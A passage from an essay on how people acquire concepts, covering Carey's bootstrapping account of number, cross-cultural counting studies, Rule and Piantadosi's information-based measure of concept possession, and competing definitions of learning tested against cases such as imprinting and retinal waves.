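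Another complaint is that Carey says too little about the analogy itself. The philosopher Jacob Beck (2017) noted that many commentators could not tell what bootstrapping was meant to be or how it worked. Larger groups differ from smaller ones in many ways, such as how much space they take up, so something must lead the child to compare them by the one extra member. But if she already thinks of each group as having one more than the last, she may seem to have the concept that bootstrapping should explain. Beck answers that the way the mind carries out its computations can guide a learner even if she does not represent how it does so. Carey makes a similar point about the first few numbers. A child who pairs two things with three can notice that one is left over without any idea of an endless series of numbers.

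### Counting without understanding

Carey's account implies that a child who passes the give-a-number task has understood that the next number word means one more. Later experiments have made this doubtful. When somebody adds one thing to a group of known size, about half of the children who have recently begun to count correctly cannot say how many there are now, even though the answer is the next number word. Children do not show that they understand that every number has a next one until around five and a half, a year or two after they begin to count correctly. In another experiment, four-year-olds shared out fifteen sweets equally among three recipients and counted one of the shares. Most could not say how many sweets the other two had, though most five-year-olds could.

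Carey and Barner leave open whether the jump is a moment of insight or the child has just learned another routine that she follows without understanding. They think she comes to understand how counting works by counting repeatedly. As evidence, they report that training in the effects of adding one helped children who could already count correctly but not those who couldn't, though both groups had done equally badly before the training.

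This finding is less of a problem for the 2012 model, because a child could follow its recursive program without realising that adding one thing always moves the answer to the next number word. But if she hands over seven fish by following a routine she does not understand, whether she has the concept SEVEN depends on how much understanding the concept requires.

### People who count differently

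If children need a count list to acquire SEVEN, people without one should not have the concept. Many languages have had words only for numbers up to two or three. According to Carey, studies of the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no count list, have found only the representations of number that infants also have. She says the same of studies of deaf people who grew up without a sign language and made up their own gestures. But Piantadosi and colleagues cite evidence that people without number words can match one large group of things exactly with another. These people may understand what it is for two groups to be equal in number, and lack only a way to keep track of a particular large number.

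Peoples with and without count lists also differ in many other ways, so it is useful to compare people within a single culture. This is possible among the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian lowlands, because Tsimane' adults vary considerably in how high they can count. In 2022 Benjamin Pitt, Edward Gibson and Steven Piantadosi reported that thirty Tsimane' adults, asked to match groups of objects, did so exactly only within the range they could count and approximated beyond it. People who are good at thinking about exact numbers may learn to count higher, but that would not explain why the matching became approximate once the number words ran out.

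Tsimane' children go through the same stages as American children in the give-a-number task, but some years later, which suggests that the stages do not simply reflect the child's age. Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues reported in 2017 that some Tsimane' children who had mastered counting did not understand exact equality between groups of objects, while some who had not mastered counting did. This is evidence against the idea that understanding grows out of counting.

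A count list also cannot be the only way to reach large exact numbers, since people must have made the first one without having one to learn from. Carey and Barner think they began with tallies, matching things one by one with stones, fingers or other body parts. In some dialects of Hup, an Amazonian language, the word for five means "one hand". On this view, our ancestors used one-to-one matching to show that groups were equal in number and only later had words for the results, whereas a modern child learns the words first and then has to work out what they mean.

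### Could the child already express SEVEN?

The philosopher Georges Rey accepts that children may come to use number concepts by bootstrapping, but denies that bootstrapping increases their expressive power. In *Innate and Learned*, Rey (2014) argues that a child must understand an analogy to draw it, and must be able to express a generalisation to confirm it. The evidence also never settles which generalisation to make. Nelson Goodman showed this with the made-up word "grue", which applies to green things examined before a certain future date and to blue things not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but nobody concludes that all emeralds are grue. Likewise, a child could take "five" to be the name of one particular group of things, but does not. Rey infers that her mind could express the right hypothesis from the start, and favoured it.

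Rey distinguishes between possessing a concept and manifesting it. A child manifests SEVEN when she can use it in her thinking now, and possesses it if she has the potential to do so. Experiments such as the give-a-number task show only which concepts she manifests. In his view, expressive power depends on which concepts she possesses.

Carey replies that possession in this sense is empty. Even the most extreme empiricist would agree that newborns possess QUARK, since some of them will grow up to be physicists. The question becomes interesting only when we specify which primitives a newborn can actually use and how she learns from them. Carey illustrates this with indigo buntings, which migrate at night and steer by the stars. As nestlings, they watch the sky turn and remember the pattern of stars around the centre of rotation, which shows them where north is. Nestlings shown a planetarium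 sky that turned around a different point later steered by that point. They could have learned any of a vast number of patterns, but nobody supposes that all these patterns were already in the nestling's brain for it to choose from.

Carey gives a similar answer to Goodman's problem. A child does not have to rule out every conceivable meaning of "five", because most of them never occur to her. By the time she learns the number words, she knows from grammar that they behave like "some" and "many" and not like names. She then compares two particular orders, that of the words and that of the groups, which suggest only a few generalisations.

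The bunting example is a good reply to the view that unlearned concepts are stored ready-made in the mind, but a weaker reply to Fodor's 1975 argument. That argument requires only that a mind's primitives and rules of combination be sufficient to express SEVEN, even if the mind does not yet contain that concept. Logicians have defined the whole numbers either from the number one and the relation of being the next number, or from logic together with the principle that groups are equal in number if their members pair off exactly. If three-year-olds have the concepts and logic that one of these definitions requires, their minds could already express SEVEN, even if no child ever arrives at the concept that way.

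Carey concedes that she does not know what logic children start with. If it turned out to be enough for arithmetic, she would withdraw her claim that bootstrapping increases expressive power, but she would still maintain that bootstrapping is how children learn to use number concepts. She doubts that it is enough, because she suspects that early logic consists largely of processes that the child cannot use to construct definitions, and because mathematicians defined the whole numbers in logical terms only after some two thousand years of formal logic. This history shows that such definitions are hard to find, but not that children lack the means to express them.

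Rey suggests as a compromise that concepts are innate and that people often learn them as well. Bootstrapping would then expand what a child can actually think about, which interests Carey, without expanding what the child's mind could in principle express, which interested Fodor. Carey is happy to study how children come to manifest concepts, but she rejects the rest of the compromise. In her view, only the primitives that a child can use matter to expressive power, and a two-year-old has none that represents exactly seven things.

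## How much information a concept requires and where it comes from

Rey thinks a two-year-old's mind can already express SEVEN, and Carey disagrees. The psychologists Rule and Piantadosi hold that human minds can express every concept, so nobody acquires a concept by gaining expressive power. They think learning reduces the information a person still needs before she can think with a concept, and they propose a way to measure that information.

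### A mind that can already express everything

Some systems of symbols cannot gain expressive power because they can already express every computation. Computer scientists call them Turing-universal, after the mathematician Alan Turing, who described such a system in 1936. A universal system can be very small. SK combinatory logic has only two symbols, with one rule for each:

K x y → x

S x y z → x z (y z)

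K takes two inputs and returns the first. S takes three inputs, applies each of the first two to the third, and then applies the first result to the second.

These rules are enough to build logic. Let K mean "true", because it picks the first of two things, and let S K mean "false", because S K x y turns into K y (x y) and then into y, the second. The concept OR can then be written as

S (S K K) (K K)

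If we put the truth values of two claims, P and Q, after this formula, the rules turn the expression into P K Q. If P is true, that is K K Q, which becomes K, meaning "true". If P is false, it is S K K Q, which becomes Q, so the answer is "true" only if Q is.

The participant who learned what a dax is needed the concept OR to guess that daxes are small or red. A mind with the combinators S and K could have built OR. Rule and Piantadosi believe it could also build SMALL, RED, CAUSE and SEVEN, because they take concepts to be computations and a universal system can express all computations. So they accept Fodor's 1975 conclusion that learning cannot add to what the mind can in theory express, but they deny that this bears on whether people learn concepts.

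Turing discussed a similar puzzle in 1950. A machine's rules determine how it will react to anything that happens to it, so it may seem unable to learn. He answered that learning changes a more limited kind of rule, with "only an ephemeral validity".

Rule and Piantadosi give two reasons to think that human minds are universal. Turing modelled his machine on a human clerk who calculates with pencil and paper. People also master universal systems, such as programming languages, and can work out how these systems will behave. Rule and Piantadosi say that this would be impossible if people were not universal themselves.

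However, the paper may account for much of this ability. Rule 110, a universal system, consists of a row of black and white squares and eight rules for producing the next row. A clerk with enough paper could run any computation this way by looking up one rule at a time. The clerk and the paper together make a universal system, but a mind that can only look up eight rules is not one. Rule and Piantadosi say they mean something stronger, that minds can put together, carry out and analyse any computation, but the clerk's work is not evidence for that.

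In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini (2025) argues that a brain without outside storage is equivalent to a very large finite state automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. He accepts that people who have a language are universal in an idealised sense, because they can follow any instructions they can memorise until they run out of memory. If universality depends on language, a child may not have it before she learns to talk, and learning to talk could then increase her expressive power. Rule and Piantadosi's evidence comes mostly from educated adults, but Fodor and Carey were arguing about what children start with.

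The answer also depends on what a concept is. The same program can count votes in one office and sheep in another, so a mind that can run every program does not automatically have a concept of votes. On Fodor's theory, a symbol represents zebras only if it has the right causal link to zebras, and no formula in S and K supplies that link. Rule and Piantadosi avoid choosing a theory of meaning and assume only that the mind is a computation. On that assumption, a newborn has every computation, but she has the concept ZEBRA only if meaning depends on computation alone. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) similarly argues that the language-of-thought theory cannot explain how a creature first comes to have meaningful symbols, because the theory starts with a system that already handles them.

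### Parts that are not concepts

Fodor argued in 1981 that most word-sized concepts have no parts, because nobody can define them. Rule and Piantadosi agree that the search for definitions has mostly failed, but think he looked for the wrong kind of part. A computer builds the letter A from bits, not from simpler letters. DACHSHUND could likewise be made of simple computations that are not themselves concepts. This might explain why nobody can define the verb "paint", since English may have no words for the concept's parts.

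If this is right, a child could build a primitive word-sized concept, one that has no other concepts as parts, by testing hypotheses made of these smaller parts.

Rule and Piantadosi offer two arguments that concepts have parts of this kind. The first is that the mind must be able to tell DOG from CAT, so the two must differ in structure. But two symbols can differ without having meaningful parts, as the letters b and d do. The second is that any computation can be written in a system such as SK logic. That is true, but a thing can be described in terms of parts without anybody having assembled it from them. We can describe a snowflake molecule by molecule without learning how it formed.

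They regard what the mind's real primitives are as an open empirical question. They have therefore weakened Fodor's inference from "indefinable" to "unlearned" without showing that children build CAUSE from smaller parts. As they point out, they have not defended traditional empiricism, since Locke's child starts with sensations, and S and K are not sensations. They also allow that people may have specialised early systems for objects, agents and number as well as simple general-purpose operations.

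### Naming chunks

Rule and Piantadosi think that limits on working memory make learning new concepts possible. They imagine a mind that can combine no more than five symbols at once, so it cannot form a concept that takes six. If it groups three symbols into a chunk and names the chunk, then does the same with three others, it can combine the two names to form a concept it could not form before.

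For example, the formula for OR above contains six symbols, so a mind limited to five cannot write it. If the mind first gives the chunk S K K the name I, the formula becomes S I (K K), which has four symbols. The mind can then name OR and use it to build something more complicated.

Chunking can let a mind with a fixed set of primitives form concepts that it could not form before. Fodor admitted in 1975 that learning a natural language might help people in much the same way. Chunking does not refute his argument, which concerned a mind with unlimited memory.

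Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023), in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, tested whether people build concepts this way. They showed people a "magic egg" with stripes and spots, which changed the number of segments in a stick by touching it. The rule was to multiply the number of segments by the number of stripes and then subtract the number of spots. One group first saw three examples involving only stripes, and then three harder ones. Another group saw the harder examples first. By the end, everyone could see the same six examples, but 37.8 per cent of the first group described the right rule, compared with 6 per cent of the second. Of the people who worked out in the first stage that one feature multiplies, 79 per cent went on to find the whole rule. Most people who saw the harder examples first began with complicated guesses, and half of these people kept their guesses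 or made them more complicated.

In another version, the later examples fitted two rules equally well, one that multiplies first and then subtracts, and one that subtracts first and then multiplies. After learning about multiplication in the first stage, 24.5 per cent of people described the rule that multiplies first, and only one person described the other. In a further pair of experiments, the proportion who multiplied first fell from 25.4 to 8.7 per cent when the researchers reversed the order of the stages. People seem to have treated whatever they learned first as a single unit.

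These experiments are good evidence that chunks make some concepts easier to find. They do not show that people could not have found the concepts without the chunks, because a few people found the rule even with the examples in the unhelpful order, and all the participants presumably knew how to multiply and subtract. Chunking also works by combining parts, so it could produce CAUSE only if CAUSE has parts, whether or not those parts are concepts.

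### Possession by degrees

Rule and Piantadosi think that possessing a concept is a matter of degree, whereas people usually assume that a person either has a concept or does not. Nobody thinks with all her concepts at once, so to think about carburetors a person must select CARBURETOR from everything she could think about. Selecting takes information, which Rule and Piantadosi measure in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and three bits among eight.

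They write T(c) for the total number of bits needed to specify a concept c, regardless of who is learning it. R(c) is the number of bits that a particular learner has to get from her environment in order to represent it. Then

degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c)

Word processors and the text of *The Hobbit* can illustrate where information comes from. The book has about 489,000 characters. Because English is partly predictable, the text contains an estimated 587,000 bits, or about 1.2 bits per character. Someone using an ordinary word processor has to type all of it. A program that displays the whole book when a single button is pressed must already have the text stored, because pressing a button cannot supply that information.

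Between these extremes is a program with 19 unlabelled buttons, one for each chapter. The user has to press them in the right order, out of 19! (about 1.2 × 10^17) possible orders. Specifying the right order takes log₂ 19!, or about 57 bits. Another program has a button for each of the book's roughly 4,850 sentences.

| What the program has | Bits the user must supply | How much of the text the program possesses |
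|---|---|---|
| A keyboard only | 587,000 | 0% |
| A button for each sentence | about 52,400 | 91% |
| A button for each chapter | about 57 | 99.99% |
| One button for the whole book | almost none | almost 100% |

Rule and Piantadosi give different figures for the sentence buttons, 36,316 bits and 94 per cent. But 36,316 is the natural logarithm of 4,850 factorial. The logarithm to base 2, which gives the number of bits, is about 52,400. The mistake is still in their revised version of July 2025, but it does not affect their argument.

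All four programs have the same expressive power, since anyone can type any text with the keyboard. They differ only in how much of *The Hobbit* they already contain. Rule and Piantadosi think minds differ in the same way. Someone thinking about carburetors right now needs no further information, so R is zero and she fully possesses CARBURETOR. A mind with only a few universal primitives would have to get nearly all of the concept's information from a class on car repair, so it possesses almost none of the concept.

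The indigo bunting falls in between. It learns as a nestling which stars mark north, but Rule and Piantadosi think that it already possesses most of the information it needs to navigate and gets only a little from the sky. A learner can also need more information than the concept contains. If people are inclined to think of time and space as Newton did, they may have to overcome this bias before they can acquire RELATIVITY. In that case R is larger than T, and Rule and Piantadosi call the concept "anti-possessed".

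### Does gaining confidence mean gaining a concept?

Fodor said that the participant in the dax experiment only became more confident of a guess she could already make. Rule and Piantadosi reply that gaining confidence in a concept is a way of gaining the concept. The number of bits needed to select a hypothesis with probability P is log₂(1/P). At first, SMALL OR RED had a probability of 20 per cent, so selecting it would have taken about 2.3 bits. After the small blue dax it would have taken about 1.3 bits, and after the large red dax none. On their measure, she possessed SMALL OR RED to a greater degree after each dax.

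But the same calculation gives an odd result for SMALL. Its probability dropped to zero after the large red dax, so selecting it would now take infinitely many bits. That would mean she had lost the concept SMALL, yet she uses it when she thinks that daxes are small or red.

Rule and Piantadosi could answer that possession depends on context, as they already claim. The infinite figure would then apply only to choosing a meaning for "dax", and she could still easily select SMALL when choosing a pair of shoes. This answer is sensible, but it makes the figures a measure of how ready she is to use a concept for a particular purpose. Fodor could agree that learning changes this readiness and still say that she had the concept all along. Rule and Piantadosi would have to persuade him that having a concept is nothing more than being ready, to some degree, to use it in various contexts. They do think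 something like this, because they hold that no concept is entirely out of a person's reach and that nobody possesses a concept absolutely.

### The choice of code

T is meant to be the same for every learner, but the number of bits needed to specify something depends on the code. The estimate of 587,000 bits for *The Hobbit* assumes a code that uses the regularities of English. On a keyboard with 26 letters and ten digits, all equally likely, each character takes log₂ 36, or about 5.2, bits, and the book takes about 2.5 million. If we kept T at 587,000 and measured R on this keyboard, R would exceed T, and the ordinary word processor would "anti-possess" *The Hobbit* rather than merely lack it.

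Rule and Piantadosi recognise this difficulty and appeal to a mathematical result. If we measure an object's information content by the shortest program that produces it, the measurement can differ between two universal programming languages by no more than a fixed amount, however large the object is. That amount is roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. It is negligible relative to the information in a novel, but it might be large relative to that in a single concept. A language with a built-in symbol for CAUSE can specify the concept in a few bits, while one that has to build CAUSE from S and K may need many more. Nativists and empiricists disagree about whether the mind has such a symbol, so they may also disagree about T(CAUSE).

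Psychologists who measure information in this way often let the code depend on the learner. In *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026) had 96 people learn and recall melodies. In the model that best fitted their choices, the learner stores melodies as short programs and keeps useful programs in a library. For example, she might store the notes D E F G as "go up three steps from D". A new melody takes less memory if it reuses a stored program, so the same tune can take less memory for one person than for another.

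This model fitted 53 of the 96 people better than any of the four rival models did. People also made more mistakes on the passages that needed longer programs in the model. These results support Rule and Piantadosi's view that earlier learning makes later learning easier. But the program length that predicted people's mistakes depended on what the learner already knew, as R does, and the model did not need a fixed T.

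*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and defines a concept as a description that has meaning only in relation to everything its owner has experienced. On that definition, a T that is the same for everyone would make little sense. We could still measure R and see it fall as somebody learns, but we could not say what percentage of CAUSE a newborn possesses, because that requires comparing R with such a T.

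### What the learner supplies

If a concept takes T bits and the environment supplies only R of them, the learner must have supplied the rest. Rule and Piantadosi compare this to picking avocados, where someone who picks four and ends up with ten must already have had six. The comparison leaves open how she got those six, which she may have grown or bought the day before.

The measure has the same limitation. Suppose one person learned about carburetors while working as a mechanic at a garage, and another was somehow born with the concept. If both now need equally few bits to think about carburetors, they possess CARBURETOR to the same degree. A nativist and an empiricist would describe these two people very differently, but T − R does not reflect the difference.

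The line between the learner and the environment is also not always clear. Rule and Piantadosi use "environment" to mean any source of information outside the mechanism that selects concepts, which can include the learner's own memory. Suppose a mechanic has to recall a lesson to remember what a carburetor is. She possesses the concept weakly if her memory counts as part of the environment, because she then needs a good deal of information from outside, and strongly if it counts as part of her, because she then needs hardly any.

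One could get closer to the old question by measuring R at birth and again later. The information a newborn does not need from the environment would be her unlearned share, and any later fall in R would be the information she has acquired since. Rule and Piantadosi consider the word "innate" too ambiguous to be useful, so they do not define it this way. They prefer to ask how minds get the information they need to represent their concepts.

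Even these repeated measurements would not distinguish learning from other kinds of acquisition. R might fall because a child watched many collisions, because her brain matured, or because a single experience triggered CAUSE. Rule and Piantadosi acknowledge that a process like triggering could also extract information from the environment. They reply that Bayesian models explain how evidence can rationally change the probability of a hypothesis, and so how learning can reduce R. This is a good reason to believe that learning can reduce R, but it does not establish whether learning reduced R(CAUSE) in a particular child.

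## What counts as learning

A mind can gain information without learning it, so to decide whether a child learned CAUSE we need to know what learning is. At the 2005 symposium, Stephen Laurence described how a child could acquire DOG by collecting information about dogs and assuming that they share an essence, and he called this learning. Fodor replied with a thought experiment. Suppose human minds were such that anyone who studied hydrodynamics by the usual methods suddenly acquired the concept DOG. She would have learned hydrodynamics, but nobody would say that she had learned DOG.

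Fodor wanted the experience to serve as evidence. According to the Cognitive Science Society transcript, he added that he had no idea how to spell this out, and that nobody else did either. When Laurence said that the child responds to her surroundings in a reasonable way, Fodor complained that this left open what "reasonable" means. In his view, learning means adopting a hypothesis on the basis of evidence for it, and "that's what everyone has always meant". Laurence answered that he and Margolis had not meant that. He offered to give up the word "learning", but maintained that the process did not make DOG innate and was nothing like getting a concept from a kick in the head.

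Margolis and Laurence later recalled that Fodor had asked them for a definition of learning, but in the transcript he asks for an account of the "rational relation" between an experience and the concept that results from it. "We confess that we don't have a definition to offer," they wrote. They found the request ironic because Fodor had spent decades arguing that hardly any word can be defined. This is a fair answer to a request for a definition, but Fodor could still ask what makes one way of acquiring a concept more rational than another.

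They also doubt that all cases of learning have much in common. People learn how to play the violin, what an avocado tastes like, which animals are dangerous, and social norms that nobody states. Even the same knowledge can come from quite different mechanisms. Someone can learn what is in a room by looking inside or by asking a friend, and can learn a way home from landmarks or by tracking how far and in which direction she has walked.

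Margolis and Laurence describe three features of typical learning. The learner's mind changes in response to her surroundings. The mechanism that changes it has the function of making such changes, as perception has the function of recording where the furniture is. And what she experiences is related in content to what she learns, as when someone recites a list of numbers and comes to remember those numbers. The case of Fodor's student of hydrodynamics lacks the third feature, because facts about fluids are unrelated to dogs. Margolis and Laurence can therefore explain why she has not learned DOG, though they leave open how close the relation has to be.

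### Definitions of learning

Other writers have defined learning, or at least stated conditions for it. Fodor's account is the narrowest. In 1975 he described the mechanism of concept learning as "the projection and confirmation of hypotheses", and asked what else it could be. The philosopher Louise Antony, whom Weiskopf quotes, wrote in 2001 that "to learn anything is to learn a proposition", meaning something a sentence could state.

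Many psychology textbooks define learning much more broadly, as a change in behaviour that results from experience, or as a lasting change in whatever produces the behaviour. Neuroscientists often think of learning as experience rewiring the brain. Matteo Mameli and Patrick Bateson include one version in a list of rival views, on which learning is "any change in a brain network" caused by the outside world stimulating the senses.

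The psychologist Jan De Houwer and his colleagues define learning by its effect on behaviour and leave open what happens inside the learner. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*, they mean "changes in the way a system responds to its environment" that result from regularities in that environment. A regularity can be one thing happening repeatedly, like the ticking of a clock, or two things going together, like a light and food. A single loud bang is neither, so jumping at it is not learning. Newborn babies close their hand when something touches the palm, and this reflex later disappears. On this definition, the baby has learned something if the reflex disappears because people have touched her palm many times, but not if it disappears because of changes in her brain that would have happened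 anyway.

In *The Principle of Adaptive Specialization as It Applies to Learning and Memory*, the psychologist C. R. Gallistel defines learning by its function, which is "to extract from experience properties of the environment likely to be useful" in deciding how to behave later. Gallistel (2000) describes getting audiences to accept that a learning mechanism is one by which we "acquire knowledge of the world and our place in it". He then presents them with path integration, in which an animal keeps adding up the distances and directions it has travelled, so that it always knows the direct way home. People seldom think of this as learning, since the animal does not practise anything or associate one thing with another, but it fits the definition the audience has just accepted. It fits the textbook definition less well, because the animal replaces its estimate of where it is with every step.

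Another option is to define learning by the kind of process involved. The philosopher Richard Samuels mentions a broad sense of the word that covers "any psychological process by which psychological structures are acquired". Margolis and Laurence use a stricter sense when they argue that people can learn the concept ZEBRA. The mechanisms in their account have "the function of producing new representations on the basis of relevant information" from the learner's surroundings.

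Two of their allies take similar views. Weiskopf counts as learning any "relatively long-lasting environmentally driven adaptive change in a creature's cognitive systems", provided that a psychological process brings it about. A change is adaptive in this sense if it makes the creature better at some mental task or able to do a new one, whether or not it helps the creature survive. Carey holds that learning changes a creature's representations in response to inputs that provide relevant evidence. She adds that the creature need not weigh this evidence itself, and that it is enough if a scientist can see that the inputs provide it.

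Weiskopf claims only that his conditions are sufficient for learning. Ritchie, in *What's wrong with the minimal conception of innateness in cognitive science?*, gives two conditions as necessary for every kind of learning, without claiming that they are sufficient.

- The input condition is that the process "receives environmentally caused inputs".
- The rule condition is that the process is "governed by, or conforms to, some rule for generalizing" from the information in those inputs.

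Ritchie allows many such rules, including association, induction and explicit hypothesis testing. He accepts rules described by either psychologists or neuroscientists, so a rule for strengthening connections between neurons counts.

### The same cases under each definition

We can compare these definitions by applying them to the same ten cases. In the first, a participant in an experiment works out what "dax" means. In the others:

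- Someone memorises a phone number by repeating it.
- A man who has moved to a house beside a railway stops noticing the trains. This is habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps happening.
- A dog starts to salivate at a light because food has always followed it. This is conditioning.
- A gosling imprints on its mother.
- A young indigo bunting fixes north by watching the night sky turn.
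- Waves of spontaneous activity in the retina tune an animal's visual pathway before it can see.
- A few wobbly figures trigger the concept TRIANGLE in a child.
- A pill gives someone a command of Latin.
- A blow to the head gives someone a new concept.

Most of the writers discuss only a few of these cases, so many of the answers below come from applying their wording to the rest.

| Case | Testing hypotheses | Lasting change from experience | Behaviour changed by regularities | Extracting information about the world | Any psychological process yielding a new structure | Function of building representations from information | Ritchie's two conditions |
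|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out "dax" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Met |
| Phone number | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Habituation | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Met |
| Conditioning | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Met |
| Imprinting | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Met |
| Indigo bunting | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Met |
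| Retinal waves | No | No | No | No | No | No | Not met |
| Triggering | No | Yes | Unclear | No | No | No | Not met |
| Latin pill | No | Unclear | No | No | No | No | Not met |
| Blow to the head | No | Unclear | No | No | No | No | Not met |

Everyone agrees that the participant in the dax experiment learns something and that the animal in the retinal waves case does not. Nobody clearly counts the pill or the blow to the head as learning. Most of the disagreement about the other cases comes from the two broadest definitions, in terms of lasting change or behaviour, and from the narrowest, in terms of hypotheses.

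### Memorising, habituation and conditioning

Antony could say that someone who memorises a phone number learns the proposition that this is her friend's number, but the person believed that as soon as her friend told her. She repeats the number so that she will not forget it, and the repetition gives her no further evidence. Weiskopf uses the example of people who learn to answer "XOL" when they see "WEV". We can state a proposition about the link between the two strings, but what these people acquire is a tendency for one string to bring the other to mind. Fodor could concede that people learn such things without testing hypotheses, and say that he was writing only about concepts. He remarked in 1975 that there was no good classification of the kinds of learning, and the phone number example does not show how anybody learns a concept.

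The phone number is also a problem for Ritchie, because someone who memorises seven digits does not generalise from them. Ritchie might reply that the person memorising the number ignores her friend's accent and tone of voice and keeps only the digits, and so follows a rule for abstracting. He must have something this loose in mind, because he includes deduction among his rules, and deducing a conclusion need not involve generalising either. But if ignoring a tone of voice is enough to meet the rule condition, almost any act of perceiving meets it.

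Habituation is clearly learning on De Houwer's definition, since the repeated noise of the trains changes how the man responds. It is less clear whether he has extracted information, because he may have stored a representation of the noise and of the fact that nothing follows it, or some connection in his brain may simply have weakened. De Houwer's definition has trouble with fatigue. A muscle that tires after a hundred electric shocks responds differently to the next one because of a regularity in its environment, but it has not learned anything. A defender could require the change to last, but then the man by the railway may not have learned anything if the trains annoy him again after a two-week holiday.

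The history of conditioning shows that De Houwer has a good reason to keep mental processes out of the definition. Until the early 1970s, many psychologists thought that conditioning simply was the unconscious forming of links between a stimulus and a response. When researchers found very little evidence that adults form such links, many lost interest in conditioning altogether. Yet people who repeatedly get a shock after a light do come to fear the light, which still needs explaining. Some psychologists now think that these people form a belief, such as that the light means a shock is coming. If so, conditioning may involve testing hypotheses, at least in humans. On Fodor's definition, then, we could not tell whether a conditioned person had learned anything until psychologists had settled how conditioning works.

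People and animals often learn things without showing it, which is a problem for De Houwer's definition. Rats that explore a maze with no food in it behave much like other rats until somebody puts food there, and then they find it sooner. De Houwer can say that the earlier exploration caused the later change, but not that the rats had learned anything until their behaviour changed. The same problem arises for concepts, since a child may be able to think about justice for months before she does anything that reveals it.

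### Imprinting and grammar

Fodor gives imprinting as an example of acquiring something without learning it. Marcus (2022), though himself a nativist, counts it as learning in *5 myths about learning and innateness*. He takes learning to be tuning "parameters to data", and a young bird does this when it adjusts its idea of its mother to what it sees.

Those who call imprinting learning and those who deny it can both be partly right if, as Weiskopf holds, the bird has an unlearned idea of a mother and learns only which object is its mother. He thinks the bird entertains simple hypotheses of the form "this one is mother" when it chooses. If he is right, this part of imprinting counts as learning even by Fodor's definition. We can often settle such disputes by asking what the animal is supposed to have learned.

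The same distinction applies to grammar. In English, a verb comes before its object, as in "eat apples", while in Japanese it comes after. On one theory in Chomsky's tradition, children are born with a small set of switches for such differences and set them according to the language they hear, so the range of possible grammars is unlearned. Weiskopf argues that a child still has to learn which grammar the people around her use, since she must find the boundaries between phrases and notice which kinds of words occur at them. Once she has set the switches, the rest of the grammar follows without further inference.

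Marcus agrees that setting the switches is learning, but Ritchie takes poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments to imply that children acquire parts of grammar by triggering, because the speech they hear contains too little information for any rule of generalisation to work on. Their disagreement is partly factual. A child who needs to hear many sentences and gradually becomes surer where verbs go is treating the sentences as evidence, but if a single sentence sets the switch permanently, Ritchie's description seems better.

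### The indigo bunting

Carey also uses the indigo bunting to show that animals can learn without testing hypotheses. An inborn picture of the North Star would eventually become wrong, because the earth's axis slowly shifts, and in the distant future the bright star nearest to north will be Vega instead of Polaris. So each nestling has to find and store the right pattern of stars for itself. A bird that cannot see the sky as a nestling never learns where north is, however long it watches the stars later.

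Carey thinks that testing hypotheses involves considering alternatives and choosing among them on the basis of evidence, and the bird only considers one pattern. One could reply that the bird's possible outcomes form a space of hypotheses, and that the sky determines which one the bird ends up with. Paul Smolensky set out an argument of this form at the 2005 symposium. If we list every state a learning system could end up in and call the list its hypothesis space, it follows that all learning is hypothesis testing and that nobody ever ends up with anything new. Smolensky's point was that such an argument is true by definition and does not explain what the possible states are or how a learner reaches one of them.

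Fodor called this trivialising and insulting. He replied that a hypothesis has a logical structure, and that nobody can say what would confirm it without knowing that structure. This is a good defence of his argument against Smolensky, but it means he cannot describe the bunting as testing hypotheses, because the bird's stored pattern of stars does not appear to have a logical structure. If Fodor's definition covered all learning, the bunting would not learn where north is. This is hard to accept, because the nestling gets north right as a result of what it saw.

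### Retinal waves

A relay station between the eyes and the visual cortex has alternating layers for signals from the left and right eyes. In mammals, chemical signals first separate the layers roughly. Then, before the animal can see, bursts of activity sweep across each retina and sharpen the separation. The connections change according to a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between cells that are active at the same time. Many researchers believe that brains learn from experience by rules of this kind.

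Ritchie therefore thinks the process meets his rule condition but not his input condition, because the activity starts in the eye. He contrasts mammals with tadpoles of the frog *Xenopus*, whose retinas are also spontaneously active, but not in waves. What the tadpoles see therefore has to shape the pathway. Ritchie says that tadpoles may, in an important sense, learn what mammals acquire without learning.

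A critic might find this line arbitrary, because cells in the relay station receive signals without detecting whether light caused them, but the outcome depends on the surroundings only in the tadpole. A tadpole raised in the dark would lack the activity that shapes its pathway, whereas a mammal's waves would shape its pathway in the same way whatever there was to see.

But the input condition may be too strict for other kinds of learning. Margolis and Laurence allow that some learning might be entirely *a priori*, or based on reasoning alone. Suppose a mathematician lying awake in the dark proves that there is no largest prime number. She has learned something, though her surroundings supplied no evidence for it that night. Ritchie could answer that she once learned about numbers from other people, or that he is interested in how abilities first develop. Neither answer explains why her reasoning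 should not count as learning.

The retinal waves are not learning in Samuels's broad sense either, but only because they are not a psychological process. Ritchie objects to relying on this border between psychology and neuroscience. If scientists found that learning was a neural process that psychology could not explain, nothing would count as learning in Samuels's sense.

### Pills, hormones and blows to the head

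A pill that gave someone knowledge of Latin would leave her with a useful and lasting ability, but Weiskopf denies that she would have learned Latin. The pill would rewire her brain without involving memory, attention, perception or motivation, and she would skip the years of adjustment through which students normally come to know the language.

Canaries are a real case of this sort, since they can acquire their song through hormones. Timothy Gardner and his colleagues reported in 2005 that young canaries kept apart from other canaries could imitate irregular, computer-generated songs quite well. When the researchers gave them testosterone to bring on adulthood, the birds soon switched to normal canary song, which they had never heard. Weiskopf concludes that they had learned the irregular songs but not the normal one. Nearly everyone would agree, since the hormone contains no information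 about the song.

Whether the pill counts as learning on the textbook definition depends on what "experience" means. If it covers anything that happens to a person, swallowing a pill is an experience, and so is a blow to the head. If it covers only what she perceives, neither brings about learning, since she perceives only the taste of the pill or the pain of the blow. De Houwer's definition excludes a single pill because it is not a regularity. But a pill every morning for a month would be one, and it would change how she responds to Latin. So the definition appears to count a month of pills as learning but not a single pill, although the two cases don't seem to differ in any important way.

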